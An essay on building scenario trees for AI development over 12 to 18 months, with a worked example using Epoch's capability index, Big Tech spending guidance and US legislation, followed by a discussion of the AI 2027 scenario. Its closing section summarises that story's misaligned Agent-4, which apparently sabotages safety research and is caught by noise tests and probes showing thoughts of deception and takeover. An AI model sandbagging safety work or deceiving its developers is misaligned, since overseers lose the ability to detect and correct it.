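# Scenario trees for near-term AI development: how observed events select the branch

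## What a scenario tree is

A scenario tree is a set of possible futures that share a starting point and split at stated points. Operations researchers use these trees to plan power systems and investments, and intelligence analysts draw similar ones when they follow a foreign crisis. Scenario trees are useful for AI development because a few uncertain events (a model release, a new law, a serious accident) could send the next year in different directions, and readers want to know in advance which observations will determine the direction. A near-term tree covers roughly the next 12 to 18 months.

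A small example shows the parts of a scenario tree. On 1 March, a family has 4,000 euros in savings and an old car that has done 190,000 kilometres and is due for its yearly inspection on 20 March. This dated statement of present facts is the *root node*, and every future in the tree starts from it. The inspection creates the first *split*, a point where the tree divides because one uncertain matter can turn out in several ways. Each outcome, with what follows from it, is a *branch*, so this split has one branch where the car passes and one where it fails. On the failing branch, a second split is whether the repair bill comes to more or less than 1,500 euros. On the passing branch, the question is instead whether the car will survive the August holiday. The tree's *window*, the period it covers, is the six months from 1 March to the end of August. A *path* is a full route from the root node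 to the end of the window, such as "fails, and the bill exceeds 1,500 euros".

On 20 March the testing station issues a certificate that records a pass or a fail, and the family then knows which branch of the first split it is on. This is a *trigger*, an observable event with a source, a threshold and a date that by definition selects a branch. A new rattle from the exhaust in the second week of March is only an *indicator*, because it makes failure more likely but some rattling cars pass. The family might also sell the car on 15 March, in which case neither branch happens. A well-made tree therefore includes a *residual branch* for every outcome that the named branches leave out.

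*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) states that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and "unambiguously evaluable" to be of value. That description also fits a trigger. The paper uses "indicator" to mean a variable with enough data to extrapolate a trend, such as the computing power used to train leading models. In a scenario tree, anything observable can be an indicator.

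### The formal version

The exact definition comes from multistage stochastic programming, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions made in sequence as information gradually arrives. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Multistage Stochastic Programming*, build the tree stage by stage. The root node represents the first decision, made before anything has been observed. It has one child node for each possible outcome of the first uncertain quantity, ξ₁. Each of those nodes has one child for each possible outcome of the second quantity, ξ₂, given the outcome of ξ₁, and so on until the last stage. Exactly one path leads from the root to each end node, or leaf, and that path is called a scenario.

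Probabilities sit on the connections. If p(i, j) is the probability of moving to node j once history has reached node i, then at every split the values of p(i, j) over all the children j add up to 1. The root has probability 1. Chen and Liu (2021), in *A Distributed Algorithm for Multi-scale Multi-stage Stochastic Programs*, give the rule for the rest: a node's probability is its parent's probability times the conditional probability on the connection between them. Applied all the way down, this gives

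P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each factor is conditional on everything before it. If the family puts failure at 0.4, and a large bill at 0.5 once the car has failed, the path through both has probability 0.2. The conditional wording matters. "How likely is a large repair bill?" is a different question, and its answer does not belong on that connection.

Observing an indicator changes these probabilities according to Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of cars that fail had a rattle beforehand, compared with 20% of cars that pass. Hearing the rattle then triples the odds of failure from 2:3 to 2:1, raising the probability from 0.4 to about 0.67. A trigger, such as a certificate marked "fail", settles which branch occurred, so that branch's probability goes to 1 and its siblings' probabilities go to 0. The family can then write a new root node that includes the failed car, which is called *re-rooting*.

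The last rule in the definition, called non-anticipativity, is that a decision may use only what the decision maker has observed so far. Writers of stories about the future break this rule most easily. Chen and Liu express it by grouping scenarios that can't yet be told apart at each stage into bundles, and requiring the same decision throughout a bundle. In a small example from Defourny and colleagues, an agent steers an object toward a target while three random shocks push it around. Two of the seven scenarios share the first two shocks but differ in the third, which is −2 in one and +1 in the other. Because the agent has to act before the third shock arrives, its best third action is 0.667 in both scenarios, a compromise weighted by their probabilities. If it knew the shock in advance, it would choose 2 in the first scenario and −1 in the second.

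Applied to AI, the rule means that a government must make the same preparations in March whether or not an accident happens in September, because the two branches have not yet split. A scenario breaks the rule if officials act in the spring on a worry that only the events of the autumn would justify.

The same rule separates a tree from a collection of stories. *Scentree* (Pachón-García, Solà Vilalta and Heredia, 2026) distinguishes a scenario fan, which is a set of complete trajectories, from a scenario tree, which groups those trajectories by the history they share. The fan does not explicitly record what a decision maker knows at each stage. Four separately written accounts of next year in AI form a fan until someone marks where they diverge and which event separates them.

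Trees also grow fast. With two branches at each split, five successive splits give 32 paths and ten give 1,024. This growth is partly useful in mathematics. *Multi-stage Stochastic Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow with Storage* (2021) says that good trees should grow exponentially with the number of stages, since otherwise they approximate the uncertainty badly. But a human reader can't use 1,024 stories, so the author has to prune, and keeping the tree as faithful as possible to the underlying probabilities may be the wrong way to do it. Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2026), in *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints*, show that a statistically accurate tree of limited size can lose the distinctions that matter most for decisions. When several histories are merged into one node, they measure the resulting regret,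 which is the expected extra cost of making one common decision instead of the best decision for each history. Under their assumptions, the regrets, weighted by the probability of each node, add up exactly to the total loss from using the tree. In their tests on energy storage and production planning, trees built to keep estimated regret low outperformed conventional trees of the same size.

The lesson seems to apply to AI, but only loosely, because nobody can compute these regrets for a ministry or a laboratory. A split can be removed if the reader would do the same thing whichever way the question turns out, even if the question is interesting. This test is harder to apply to a tree for the general public than to a tree for one client, because members of the public face different decisions.

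### Matrices, decision trees and fault trees

The best-known format in scenario work is the two-by-two matrix, in which the planner takes two extremes of each of two uncertain features and gets four scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, extends this to a three-by-three grid, which combines three timelines to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all intellectual work) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. A grid like this needs no probabilities and fits on a slide. But it has no order in time, so it doesn't show how events would move the world from one cell to another, and it treats every combination as equally worth examining. It also becomes unmanageable as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes one study of European competition law whose parameters allow 486 combinations, and another, on the risks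 of advanced AI, whose 14 parameters allow 15,116,544. The branches of a tree also multiply, but the planner can drop a question on branches where it makes no sense, as the family did with the repair bill.

A decision tree looks much more like a scenario tree, but it adds points at which somebody chooses (repair the car or scrap it) and a payoff at every leaf. The analyst works from the leaves back to the root, taking the average payoff at each chance point and the best option at each choice point, to find what to do first. With a scenario tree, readers decide for themselves what to do.

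Chance and choice are harder to separate in AI than in the textbook cases. Stochastic programming commonly assumes that uncertainty is exogenous, meaning that the planner's decisions do not alter the odds. Defourny and colleagues give capacity planning for gas and electricity as a case where this assumption is reasonable. But whether an AI laboratory delays a release is a chance event to an outside forecaster and a choice to the laboratory's directors. The forecaster can still assign a probability to the delay, but it is an estimate of what the directors will do, and they may read the tree and be influenced by it.

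A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Safety engineers start from one failure, such as "the family has no working car on 1 September", and ask what could have produced it, then what could have produced each of those causes. They join the causes with "and" where all must occur together and with "or" where any one is enough. The finished tree covers every known route to that failure and leaves out good outcomes. Its forward-running counterpart, the event tree, is the closest of these formats to a scenario tree. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a Defense Intelligence Agency training manual for American military analysts, includes the event tree among its basic techniques.

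### Where the method comes from

Credit for scenario planning usually goes to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. SRI's *Scenario planning* credits him, and *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) dates the work to the 1960s. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) adds that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. The American planners came to assign probabilities to outcomes, while the French asked more about what ought to happen.

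At the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who shaped the scenario team, knew both traditions but followed neither, insisting only that a scenario be plausible. Wack at first considered any scenario that logic could not rule out, but found that this let in too many. The team finished its first formal round in November 1971. In its 1973 scenarios, the team treated the company's business-as-usual outlook as implausible. A Middle East oil embargo followed within months, which considerably improved the method's reputation. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the many later techniques into three main schools.

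Accounts of where the two-by-two matrix came from differ. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits it to Wack at Shell in the 1970s and says most practitioners don't know about the more than two dozen other techniques. Wilkinson and Kupers say the matrix was "never core" to Shell's practice, and that people link it with the company because Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it at a consulting firm. I trust their account more because they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the team.

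Indicators have a separate history, in military intelligence. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the North Korean invasion of 1950 both surprised the US government. American agencies responded with long lists of things to watch, such as unusual troop deployments and changes of command, and a National Indications Center followed in 1954, according to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*. The training firm Pherson Associates (2012) later defined an indicator of a phenomenon as a set of observations that would very rarely occur together without it. In terms of Bayes' rule, an indicator is strong evidence when it is much less likely to appear if the phenomenon is absent.

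The two histories met in AI strategy by 2012, when a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, posted a simple probability tree. Its single split asked which transformative event would come first. For illustration, the contributor gave 0.01 to AI with benign goals, 0.52 to AI without benign goals, 0.07 to the emulation of a human brain in software, 0.35 to a catastrophe that prevented all of these, and 0.05 to a residual branch for anything else. A later version added a condition, a "private push" in which a safety-minded private investor spends at least $30 billion on brain emulation within 30 years. One commenter pointed out that the probabilities given a push should have added up to 1, as should those given no push, but they did not. Others doubted that invented numbers for so many possibilities could help anybody.

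### Why 12 to 18 months

The private push has a threshold and a deadline, which are most of what a trigger needs, but the deadline is in 2042, too late for anyone to learn from checking the tree. If the tree covers 12 to 18 months instead, its triggers fire or fail to fire while the author still remembers the reasoning and the reader still has the decision to make.

Measures also keep their meaning better over short periods. In 2009 thirteen researchers met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI and produced a loose set of milestones, including general video-game learning and reading comprehension. Ten years later Gruetzemacher and Paradice remarked that up to half of the milestones could arguably count as complete. A milestone can't serve as a trigger if people can still dispute whether it has been reached. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall a more successful forecast from the 1995 first edition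 of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which extrapolated the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the best human player in 1997. That forecast used a settled measure and looked only two years ahead. It is a single example, though, and is remembered because it succeeded. A test of AI can also stop being useful within 18 months.

A short window also limits the size of the tree. With one two-way split per quarter, a tree has 64 paths after 18 months and more than a million after five years. A short window also means the tree is replaced regularly. Wilkinson and Kupers report that scenarios stay useful for only a limited time, because people grow attached to the familiar ones, and that Shell began replacing its scenarios as needed. The choice of 12 or 18 months is somewhat arbitrary, but few laws pass and few major splits resolve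 in much less than a year.

An 18-month tree ends too early to show how slow changes turn out. An employer who adopts AI may first leave vacancies open and only reorganise the work a year or two later, and the official statistics come later still. A law has to pass, take effect, and survive its first court challenges before anyone can say what it does. The tree can record the hiring freeze or the signing of the bill, but these are at best indicators of the larger change. Two branches that look much alike in month 18 may lead to very different labour markets in year six. Shell ran into a similar limit in the 1960s, when its executives found that many of their commitments outlasted the six-year horizon of the company's financial planning system. Someone deciding whether to build a power station for data centres has the same difficulty with an 18-month tree.

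## How to build a tree from a root node, with a worked example

An author usually builds a scenario tree by writing down the present facts, then choosing the questions whose answers define the branches, then naming the events that will settle those questions, and finally putting probabilities on the branches. The example tree here starts on 5 December 2026 and ends on 31 January 2028. Its questions are how fast AI will improve, whether the biggest technology companies will cut their spending, and whether the US Congress will regulate AI developers. The root facts are real, but the probabilities are made up for illustration.

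### Dating and sourcing the root facts

The tree measures AI capability with the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 held the record score of 174. The AI company Anthropic had released the model two days earlier with the announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

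The date matters because the record rises quickly. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 186 by the end of 2027 if projected from the October record and about 190 if projected from the November one, so starting 17 days later changes the projection by four points.

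The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The expected rise of 16 points is four-fifths of the gap between those two models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI also refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. Lee's earlier analysis, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by 23 October their scores were 169 and 166. A root node should therefore record both the score and the date the author read it.

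Epoch AI got its 14 points a year by fitting a straight line through the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Its earlier estimate, which put the start of the faster period in April 2024, was about 15 points a year, which adds only a point to the projection. Whether the projection starts from the record or from the fitted line matters much more. The line passes through 168 on 12 November 2026, so Fable 5.2 scored six points above it, at the very top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date. Extended to the end of 2027, the line reaches about 184, six points below the projection from the record.

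Some of that gap may exist because Epoch AI drew the line with data from 1 September, and the leading models' scores have drifted up since then. The rest could be one unusually good release or the start of faster progress, and it is too early to tell which. The forecast in this example starts from the record and comes to about 190. An author who trusts the line more would expect a figure in the mid-180s.

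The root node also needs a figure for spending. Large companies publish guidance, a forecast of their own spending. "Amazon's guidance for 2026 is $220 billion" is a fact, even though the spending is still partly a plan. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* gives that figure for Amazon's capital spending, along with $195 to $205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $130 to $145 billion for Meta. Reports differ on Microsoft. In April it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar year 2026, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*, while a Fortune report from October put its plans at about $170 billion.

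The four companies' plans add up to $740 billion, using the October figure for Microsoft and the top of each range for the others. The total is $760 billion with Microsoft's April figure, or $715 billion with the bottom of each range. An author could defend any of these totals, but has to pick one and write down how it was calculated, because guidance of $730 billion for 2027 would be a cut from $740 billion and an increase from $715 billion.

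The root node should also record how spending plans are changing. In early February 2026, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put planned spending for the same four companies at $650 billion, so their plans grew by about $90 billion during the year. Alphabet's chief financial officer said in April that the company expected its 2027 spending to "significantly increase" (Fortune, 2026).

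*Capitol Hill, Impeachment, and Today's History* (Redman, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A Republican president stays in office, so a bill still needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

### Choosing the splits

Each split should concern something the reader would act on, and it must resolve inside the window. A tree should also have few splits. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination by hand for at most about four to six uncertain features, depending on how many values each can take. The example has three splits, with three, two and two branches, which already makes 12 paths.

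Features can matter in combination, so studying each question separately can miss important differences, even though it keeps the analysis manageable. Convergence Analysis describes how Hua and Belfield, in the study of European competition law with 486 combinations, assessed the law against most of their features one at a time. In a tree for AI development, a cut in AI spending during a year of slow progress might mean that investors have given up, while the same cut during a year of fast progress might mean that developers have found ways to do more with less hardware. A policymaker would want to respond differently to these cases, and only a tree that joins the questions about spending and progress separates them.

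Which splits to include also depends on who will read the tree. The chair of a Senate committee has some say over whether Congress passes an AI law, so the chair should probably remove that split and work out what follows from each choice.

Many people care more about whether AI can do their job than about an index of benchmarks, even though a question about the index is often easier to resolve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Mantell and Stewart report that in a similar test of 11 tasks the month before, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results. If the tree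 splits on the index, the world could therefore take the fast branch while offices change rather little.

An author could instead split on Hong's question and ask whether any model will meet the employee standard by the end of 2027. This is closer to what readers want to know, but the answer depends on the judgment of a few researchers at one organisation, who may change the tasks or stop running the test. The example uses the index because Epoch AI publishes it as a number and updates it often, but the branch names "fast", "trend" and "slow" therefore describe little more than benchmark scores.

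Trees about AI also tend to have too many splits on capability and too few on how people respond to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of two 2025 scenarios, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control as AI takes over more of the economy and government. In both, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects opposition, and lists social mechanisms that could divert or reverse a trend, including political mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, differences between regimes, and people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. His historical analogies are suggestive, not strong evidence, and he is writing about changes that could take much longer than 14 months. But legislation and corporate spending can change direction within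 a year, so the criticism applies to short trees too.

One of these mechanisms applies to the spending split. Jedlička recalls the textbook bank run, in which customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Spending on data centres depends on beliefs in a similar way. If investors decide that AI has stalled, they can force a cut even if the index has not stalled, and a large enough cut could then slow the research.

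An author could also split more directly on public resistance by asking whether 10,000 American workers will strike over AI before the end of 2027. That question has a number and a deadline, but strikes usually have several causes, so the author would have to decide beforehand how to tell whether AI was the main one.

### Writing the triggers

A trigger needs a source, a threshold, a date and a rule for settling disputes. The author should write down all four before knowing the outcome, when nobody yet has a stake in a particular reading.

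| Split | Source | Threshold | Date | Rule for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top capability score | Epoch AI's public page for the index | Fast: 196 or more. Trend: 184 to 195. Slow: 183 or less. Round to the nearest whole number. | Reading on 31 January 2028, for models released by 31 December 2027 | If the scale has changed, convert the score so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the page has gone, use the last published scores. |
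| Spending cut | Results and investor calls of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Combined guidance for calendar 2027 below $740 billion, using the top of each range | Guidance in force on 15 May 2027 | If a company gives no figure for the calendar year, multiply its first-quarter spending by four. |
| Federal AI law | Congress's public database of legislation | An act that places a legal duty on the developers of AI models because of what the models can do | Becomes law by 31 December 2027 | Two outside lawyers, named in advance, read the act. A third decides if they disagree. |

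The rounding rule is needed because Epoch AI publishes scores to two decimal places, and a score of 183.6 would otherwise fall between the slow branch and the trend branch. The month between the last eligible release and the reading gives Epoch AI time to test models that come out just before New Year. Models that score 183 and 184 select different branches even though they are more or less equally capable, since Epoch AI's 90% range for a leading model typically extends about three points either side of the score.

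The deadline for the spending trigger is based on when the companies report. In 2026, forecasts for all four were available by 6 February, but Microsoft did not give its calendar-year figure until April. A mid-May deadline allows for both rounds of results, but a cut of any size announced in October 2027 would not count. An author who wants to include later cuts can choose a later date, but readers would then wait longer for the answer.

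The definition of spending matters as much as the date. Stocktwits reported that about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft expected in April to invest in 2026 came from higher component prices, so a company's budget can grow while it buys the same amount of equipment. Companies can also lease data centres. EMARKETER reported that Meta disclosed $279 billion of future lease obligations for AI data centres in its mid-2026 results, up from $183 billion one quarter earlier. A shift from building to leasing could reduce reported capital spending and activate the trigger while the company's computing power kept growing. The example uses capital spending despite this risk because companies publish it, and nobody publishes an equally clean total for computing power.

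Defining the law event is mostly a matter of deciding which laws count. "Congress passes an AI law" would include an act that funds university research or sets up a commission, and people would disagree about what counts as "strong" in "Congress passes strong AI regulation". Whether the law imposes a duty on developers is a narrower test, and two lawyers who read the text should usually be able to agree on the answer.

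### Making the branches exclusive and complete

Exactly one branch must happen at every split. Number ranges and yes-or-no questions easily meet this requirement, so none of the three splits in the example needs a residual branch.

Branches named by their content cause more trouble because they can overlap. Suppose the political split had one branch for a federal law that regulates developers and another for a federal law that stops the states from regulating them. A single act could do both, so both branches would happen at once. The author could add a branch for the combination or ask two separate questions.

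A split on which company will hold the record at the end of 2027 would need a residual branch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the obvious candidates, and the residual branch would cover other outcomes, such as a Chinese developer or Meta holding the record, or two companies tying. (GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November 2026.) If the residual branch has a probability of 30% or 40%, the author has probably left out an outcome that should have its own branch.

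### Assigning the probabilities

Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Many questions about advanced AI have no obvious set of similar events, as Convergence Analysis notes, and expert opinion is a weak substitute. It cites a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues in which answers varied widely and changed with the wording of the question. An author can partly guard against wording effects by asking each question in two forms, such as the chance of 184 or more and the chance of 183 or less, and checking that the answers add up to 100%.

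There is more evidence for estimating the capability split, because Epoch AI publishes a prediction interval with its trend line. The interval runs from 166 to 176 on 1 January 2027. If both edges keep moving at their current rates, it will run from about 179 to about 193 by the end of that year. On that basis, the slow branch would have a probability of nearly half and the fast branch less than 5%.

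The example instead gives fast 25%, trend 55% and slow 20%, which fits an author who counts from the record of 174 and thinks progress may be speeding up. Both sets of numbers use the same data, and the disagreement is about whether Fable 5.2 was ahead of the existing trend or on a new, steeper one. An author should say this next to the probabilities so that a reader who disagrees knows which number to change.

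The next split uses conditional probabilities. In the example, the chance of a spending cut is 5% if the year is fast, 15% if it follows the trend, and 40% if it is slow. A cut is fairly unlikely in all three cases, given what the companies have announced. If Alphabet raised its spending by a fifth, the other three would have to cut their combined spending by about 8% just to keep the total at $740 billion.

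Multiplying along each path gives the following.

| Top score | Probability | Chance of a cut | Path with a cut | Path without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 23.75% |
| Trend | 55% | 15% | 8.25% | 46.75% |
| Slow | 20% | 40% | 8% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 17.5% | 82.5% |

The overall probability of a cut is the sum of the three paths that contain one:

P(cut) = (0.25 × 0.05) + (0.55 × 0.15) + (0.20 × 0.40) = 0.175

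The most likely path is "trend, no cut", at 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.4675, or 46.75%.

A common shortcut is to estimate the probabilities for the two questions separately and multiply them, as if the answers were independent. For "trend, no cut" this gives 55% times 82.5%, or about 45%, which is close to the correct figure. For "slow, cut" it gives 20% times 17.5%, or 3.5%, which is less than half of the correct 8%. The error is largest when one piece of bad news makes another more likely, and those are often the combinations readers most need to prepare for.

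### Redrawing the tree in the order of observation

The tree's splits are in the wrong order for making decisions. It splits first on the capability score, which nobody will know until January 2028, and then on the spending guidance, which everybody will know by mid-May 2027. The author chose this order because it is easier to judge how companies would react to slow progress than to infer from their reaction how slow progress has been. But someone making a decision in June 2027 will know the guidance and not the score. Under the rule of non-anticipativity, that decision can depend only on the guidance, so the spending split has to come first.

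Bayes' rule turns the probabilities around:

P(slow | cut) = P(cut | slow) × P(slow) / P(cut) = (0.40 × 0.20) / 0.175 ≈ 0.457

An observed cut therefore raises the probability of the slow branch from 20% to about 46%. The table gives the same result without a formula. A cut rules out the three paths without one, leaving paths with probabilities of 1.25%, 8.25% and 8%. Dividing each by their sum, 17.5%, makes them add up to 100% again. This method works for any observation and any number of splits, so a full list of paths is more useful than a drawing.

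Redrawn, the tree looks like this.

| Spending guidance, May 2027 | Top score, January 2028 | Probability given the guidance | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (17.5%) | Fast | 7.1% | 1.25% |
| | Trend | 47.1% | 8.25% |
| | Slow | 45.7% | 8% |
| No cut (82.5%) | Fast | 28.8% | 23.75% |
| | Trend | 56.7% | 46.75% |
| | Slow | 14.5% | 12% |

The path probabilities are the same as before, since only the order has changed. Even after a cut, the trend branch is still slightly more likely than the slow branch, because it started out much more likely. On these numbers, a newspaper headline reading "AI progress is stalling" after the cut would be slightly more likely to be false than true. The absence of a cut changes the probabilities much less, lowering the slow branch only from 20% to 14.5%, because most people expected no cut anyway.

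The 46% depends heavily on the guess that a slow year has a 40% chance of a cut. If that chance were 25%, a cut would raise the probability of the slow branch to about 34%, and if it were 60%, to about 56%. An author with limited time should probably spend it on estimating this number. How the same companies adjusted their budgets in earlier disappointing years might provide a careful estimate, though there are few such cases.

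Bayes' rule works the same way whatever the reason for the link between spending and progress, but a reader may need to know the reason. The companies may cut spending because their researchers can already see in the spring that progress is slowing. Or they may cut it for unrelated financial reasons, which would leave the developers short of computing power in the autumn. A government considering subsidising data centres could prevent the slowdown in the second case but would mostly waste its money in the first, and it cannot tell from the probabilities alone which case it is in.

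Smaller pieces of evidence can also change the probabilities between the two triggers. If the top score starts at 174 and follows the trend, it will reach about 183 on 1 July 2027. Suppose it is still 178 or lower that day, which the author would expect in 5% of fast years, 20% of trend years and 70% of slow years. The probability of the slow branch then rises from 14.5% to about 44% if there was no cut in May, or from about 46% to about 77% if there was.

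The 77% holds only if the two observations are separate evidence. If the companies cut because they expected weak results, a low score in July partly repeats the evidence from the cut. The author should then condition the July likelihoods on the cut as well as on the branch, and may have to estimate them again.

The July score is one indicator, and other measures can also serve as indicators. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, it compared its index with a combined score on mathematics tests and with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half of the time. If the index lagged in July while the time horizon kept growing at its usual rate, the author would have some reason to doubt the index.

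### Adding a third split

The political question now joins the tree. Suppose that on the path "trend, no cut" the most likely outcome is that no federal law places duties on AI developers before the end of 2027, with a probability of 70%. The most likely path becomes "trend, no cut, no law", and its probability is

0.4675 × 0.70 = 0.32725

or about 33%. No other path can overtake it, because the next largest had only 23.75% before the third split divided it further. So the best single guess about the coming year is twice as likely to be wrong somewhere as to be right throughout, although each of its parts is more likely than not. A fourth split at 70% would take it down to about 23%, and a fifth to about 16%.

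The 70% applies only to this path. The author needs five more figures for the other paths, and they should probably differ, since using 70% everywhere would assume that developments in AI don't affect politics. A fast year might alarm voters and make a law more likely, which is the kind of response that Jedlička finds missing from existing scenarios. A spending cut might persuade members of Congress that the industry is in trouble and should be left alone.

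Congress also has no fixed date for acting. The president could sign a bill in March 2027, before the spending guidance is complete, or in December, so the tree's branches have no single correct order. The list of 12 paths works whatever order events occur in, because after each event the reader can cross out the paths that have become impossible and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

### Deciding when to re-root

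Updating changes a tree's probabilities but not its root node, thresholds or end date, so the tree eventually goes out of date. By June 2027, the example would have only about seven months left to run, and its root node would describe the world as it was half a year earlier. The author then has to write a new root node, and should decide in advance what will prompt this.

In the example, the natural time to set a new root node is 15 May 2027, when the spending trigger resolves. The new root node would state the guidance and the highest score on that day as facts, and the new window would run until at least May 2028. The thresholds would also have to change. If the top score had already reached 185, a slow branch of "183 or less" would be nearly impossible, and the split would no longer separate slow progress from normal progress.

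Two other events should prompt a new root node earlier. One is a revision of the root facts. If Epoch AI refitted its index and Fable 5.2's score moved by three points, as GPT-6 Astra's did in the autumn of 2026, the old thresholds would no longer mean what the author intended. The other is a large event that the author left out of the tree, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Bayes' rule helps little in that case, because the author never estimated how likely such a war was on each branch and would have to invent the numbers afterward.

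A new capability record is a poor reason to re-root. Epoch AI counted 13 record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every seven or eight weeks. An author who re-rooted each time would replace the tree before its triggers could fire. It is better to treat new records as indicators and re-root on a schedule, perhaps every six months, with exceptions for the events above.

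The old tree should stay available, with its original date and probabilities, so that somebody can score it later. Otherwise an author whose forecasts were going badly could replace the tree, and readers could not tell re-rooting from covering up a mistake.

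## The case for one detailed story that forks late

The example tree has 12 paths, each taking up at most one line of a table. Some forecasters prefer to write out one path in full, month by month, and split it only near the end. The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes how AI might develop from the middle of 2025 until it surpasses people at everything, and has two endings. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

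Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted people to be able to judge years later who had been right about AI, but they thought claims about its future were usually too vague to check. A prediction that AI will transform the economy, for example, can hardly turn out false. *AI 2027* therefore gives specific details for late 2026, including a stock market that rose 30% that year, a leading AI company with $35 billion in annual revenue, and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington. Readers can check each of these once 2026 is over.

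Kokotajlo had written a shorter story of this kind in August 2021, covering the years up to 2026. Because he dated the events, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, could list specific misses in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. For example, the 2021 story placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they began in late 2022.

A concrete claim can still be hard to check. The leading company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain, because the authors did not want to single out a real one. A reader in December 2026 who wants to check the $35 billion has to decide which real company to treat as OpenBrain, and may be tempted to pick the one that makes the forecast look good or bad. The triggers in the example tree therefore include a rule for disputes.

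AI 2027 also says that writing a full story teaches the people who write it. "The government will step in" leaves out who steps in, on what evidence and with what powers, but a writer who has to describe October 2027 must specify all three. The paper says that predicting the arrival of superhuman AI is about as hard as predicting a third world war, but that it is still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan.

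### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued this way to the ending. They threw the draft away and started again many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays an actor such as a government or a company and pursues its interests.

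In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), Romeo Dean, another co-author, published the instructions from an early workshop. Participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages, starting in the present. The last stage had to either describe the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at most important mental work) or explain why nobody builds it by 2074. The story was good enough when an imagined critic could think of no way to make it more plausible except by cutting detail.

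This standard is clear, but it only compares a story with others that are equally detailed. The most likely path in the example tree had a probability of about 33% after just three splits. A story with dozens of events can be more likely than any other story of the same length and still be very unlikely to come true.

### The trunk and the two endings

The *trunk* is the part of the story that both endings share. It covers mid-2025 to October 2027, at first several months at a time and then month by month.

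In the trunk, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027 with a model called Agent-2. It rises to 4 in March with Agent-3, which outperforms the best human programmers, and to about 50 in September with Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, and by autumn China's leading company, DeepCent, is about two months behind.

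Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. The safety team finds two pieces of evidence of this in September. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise disturbs them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes, tools for reading a model's internal activity, also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the company's leaders worry about losing their lead to DeepCent.

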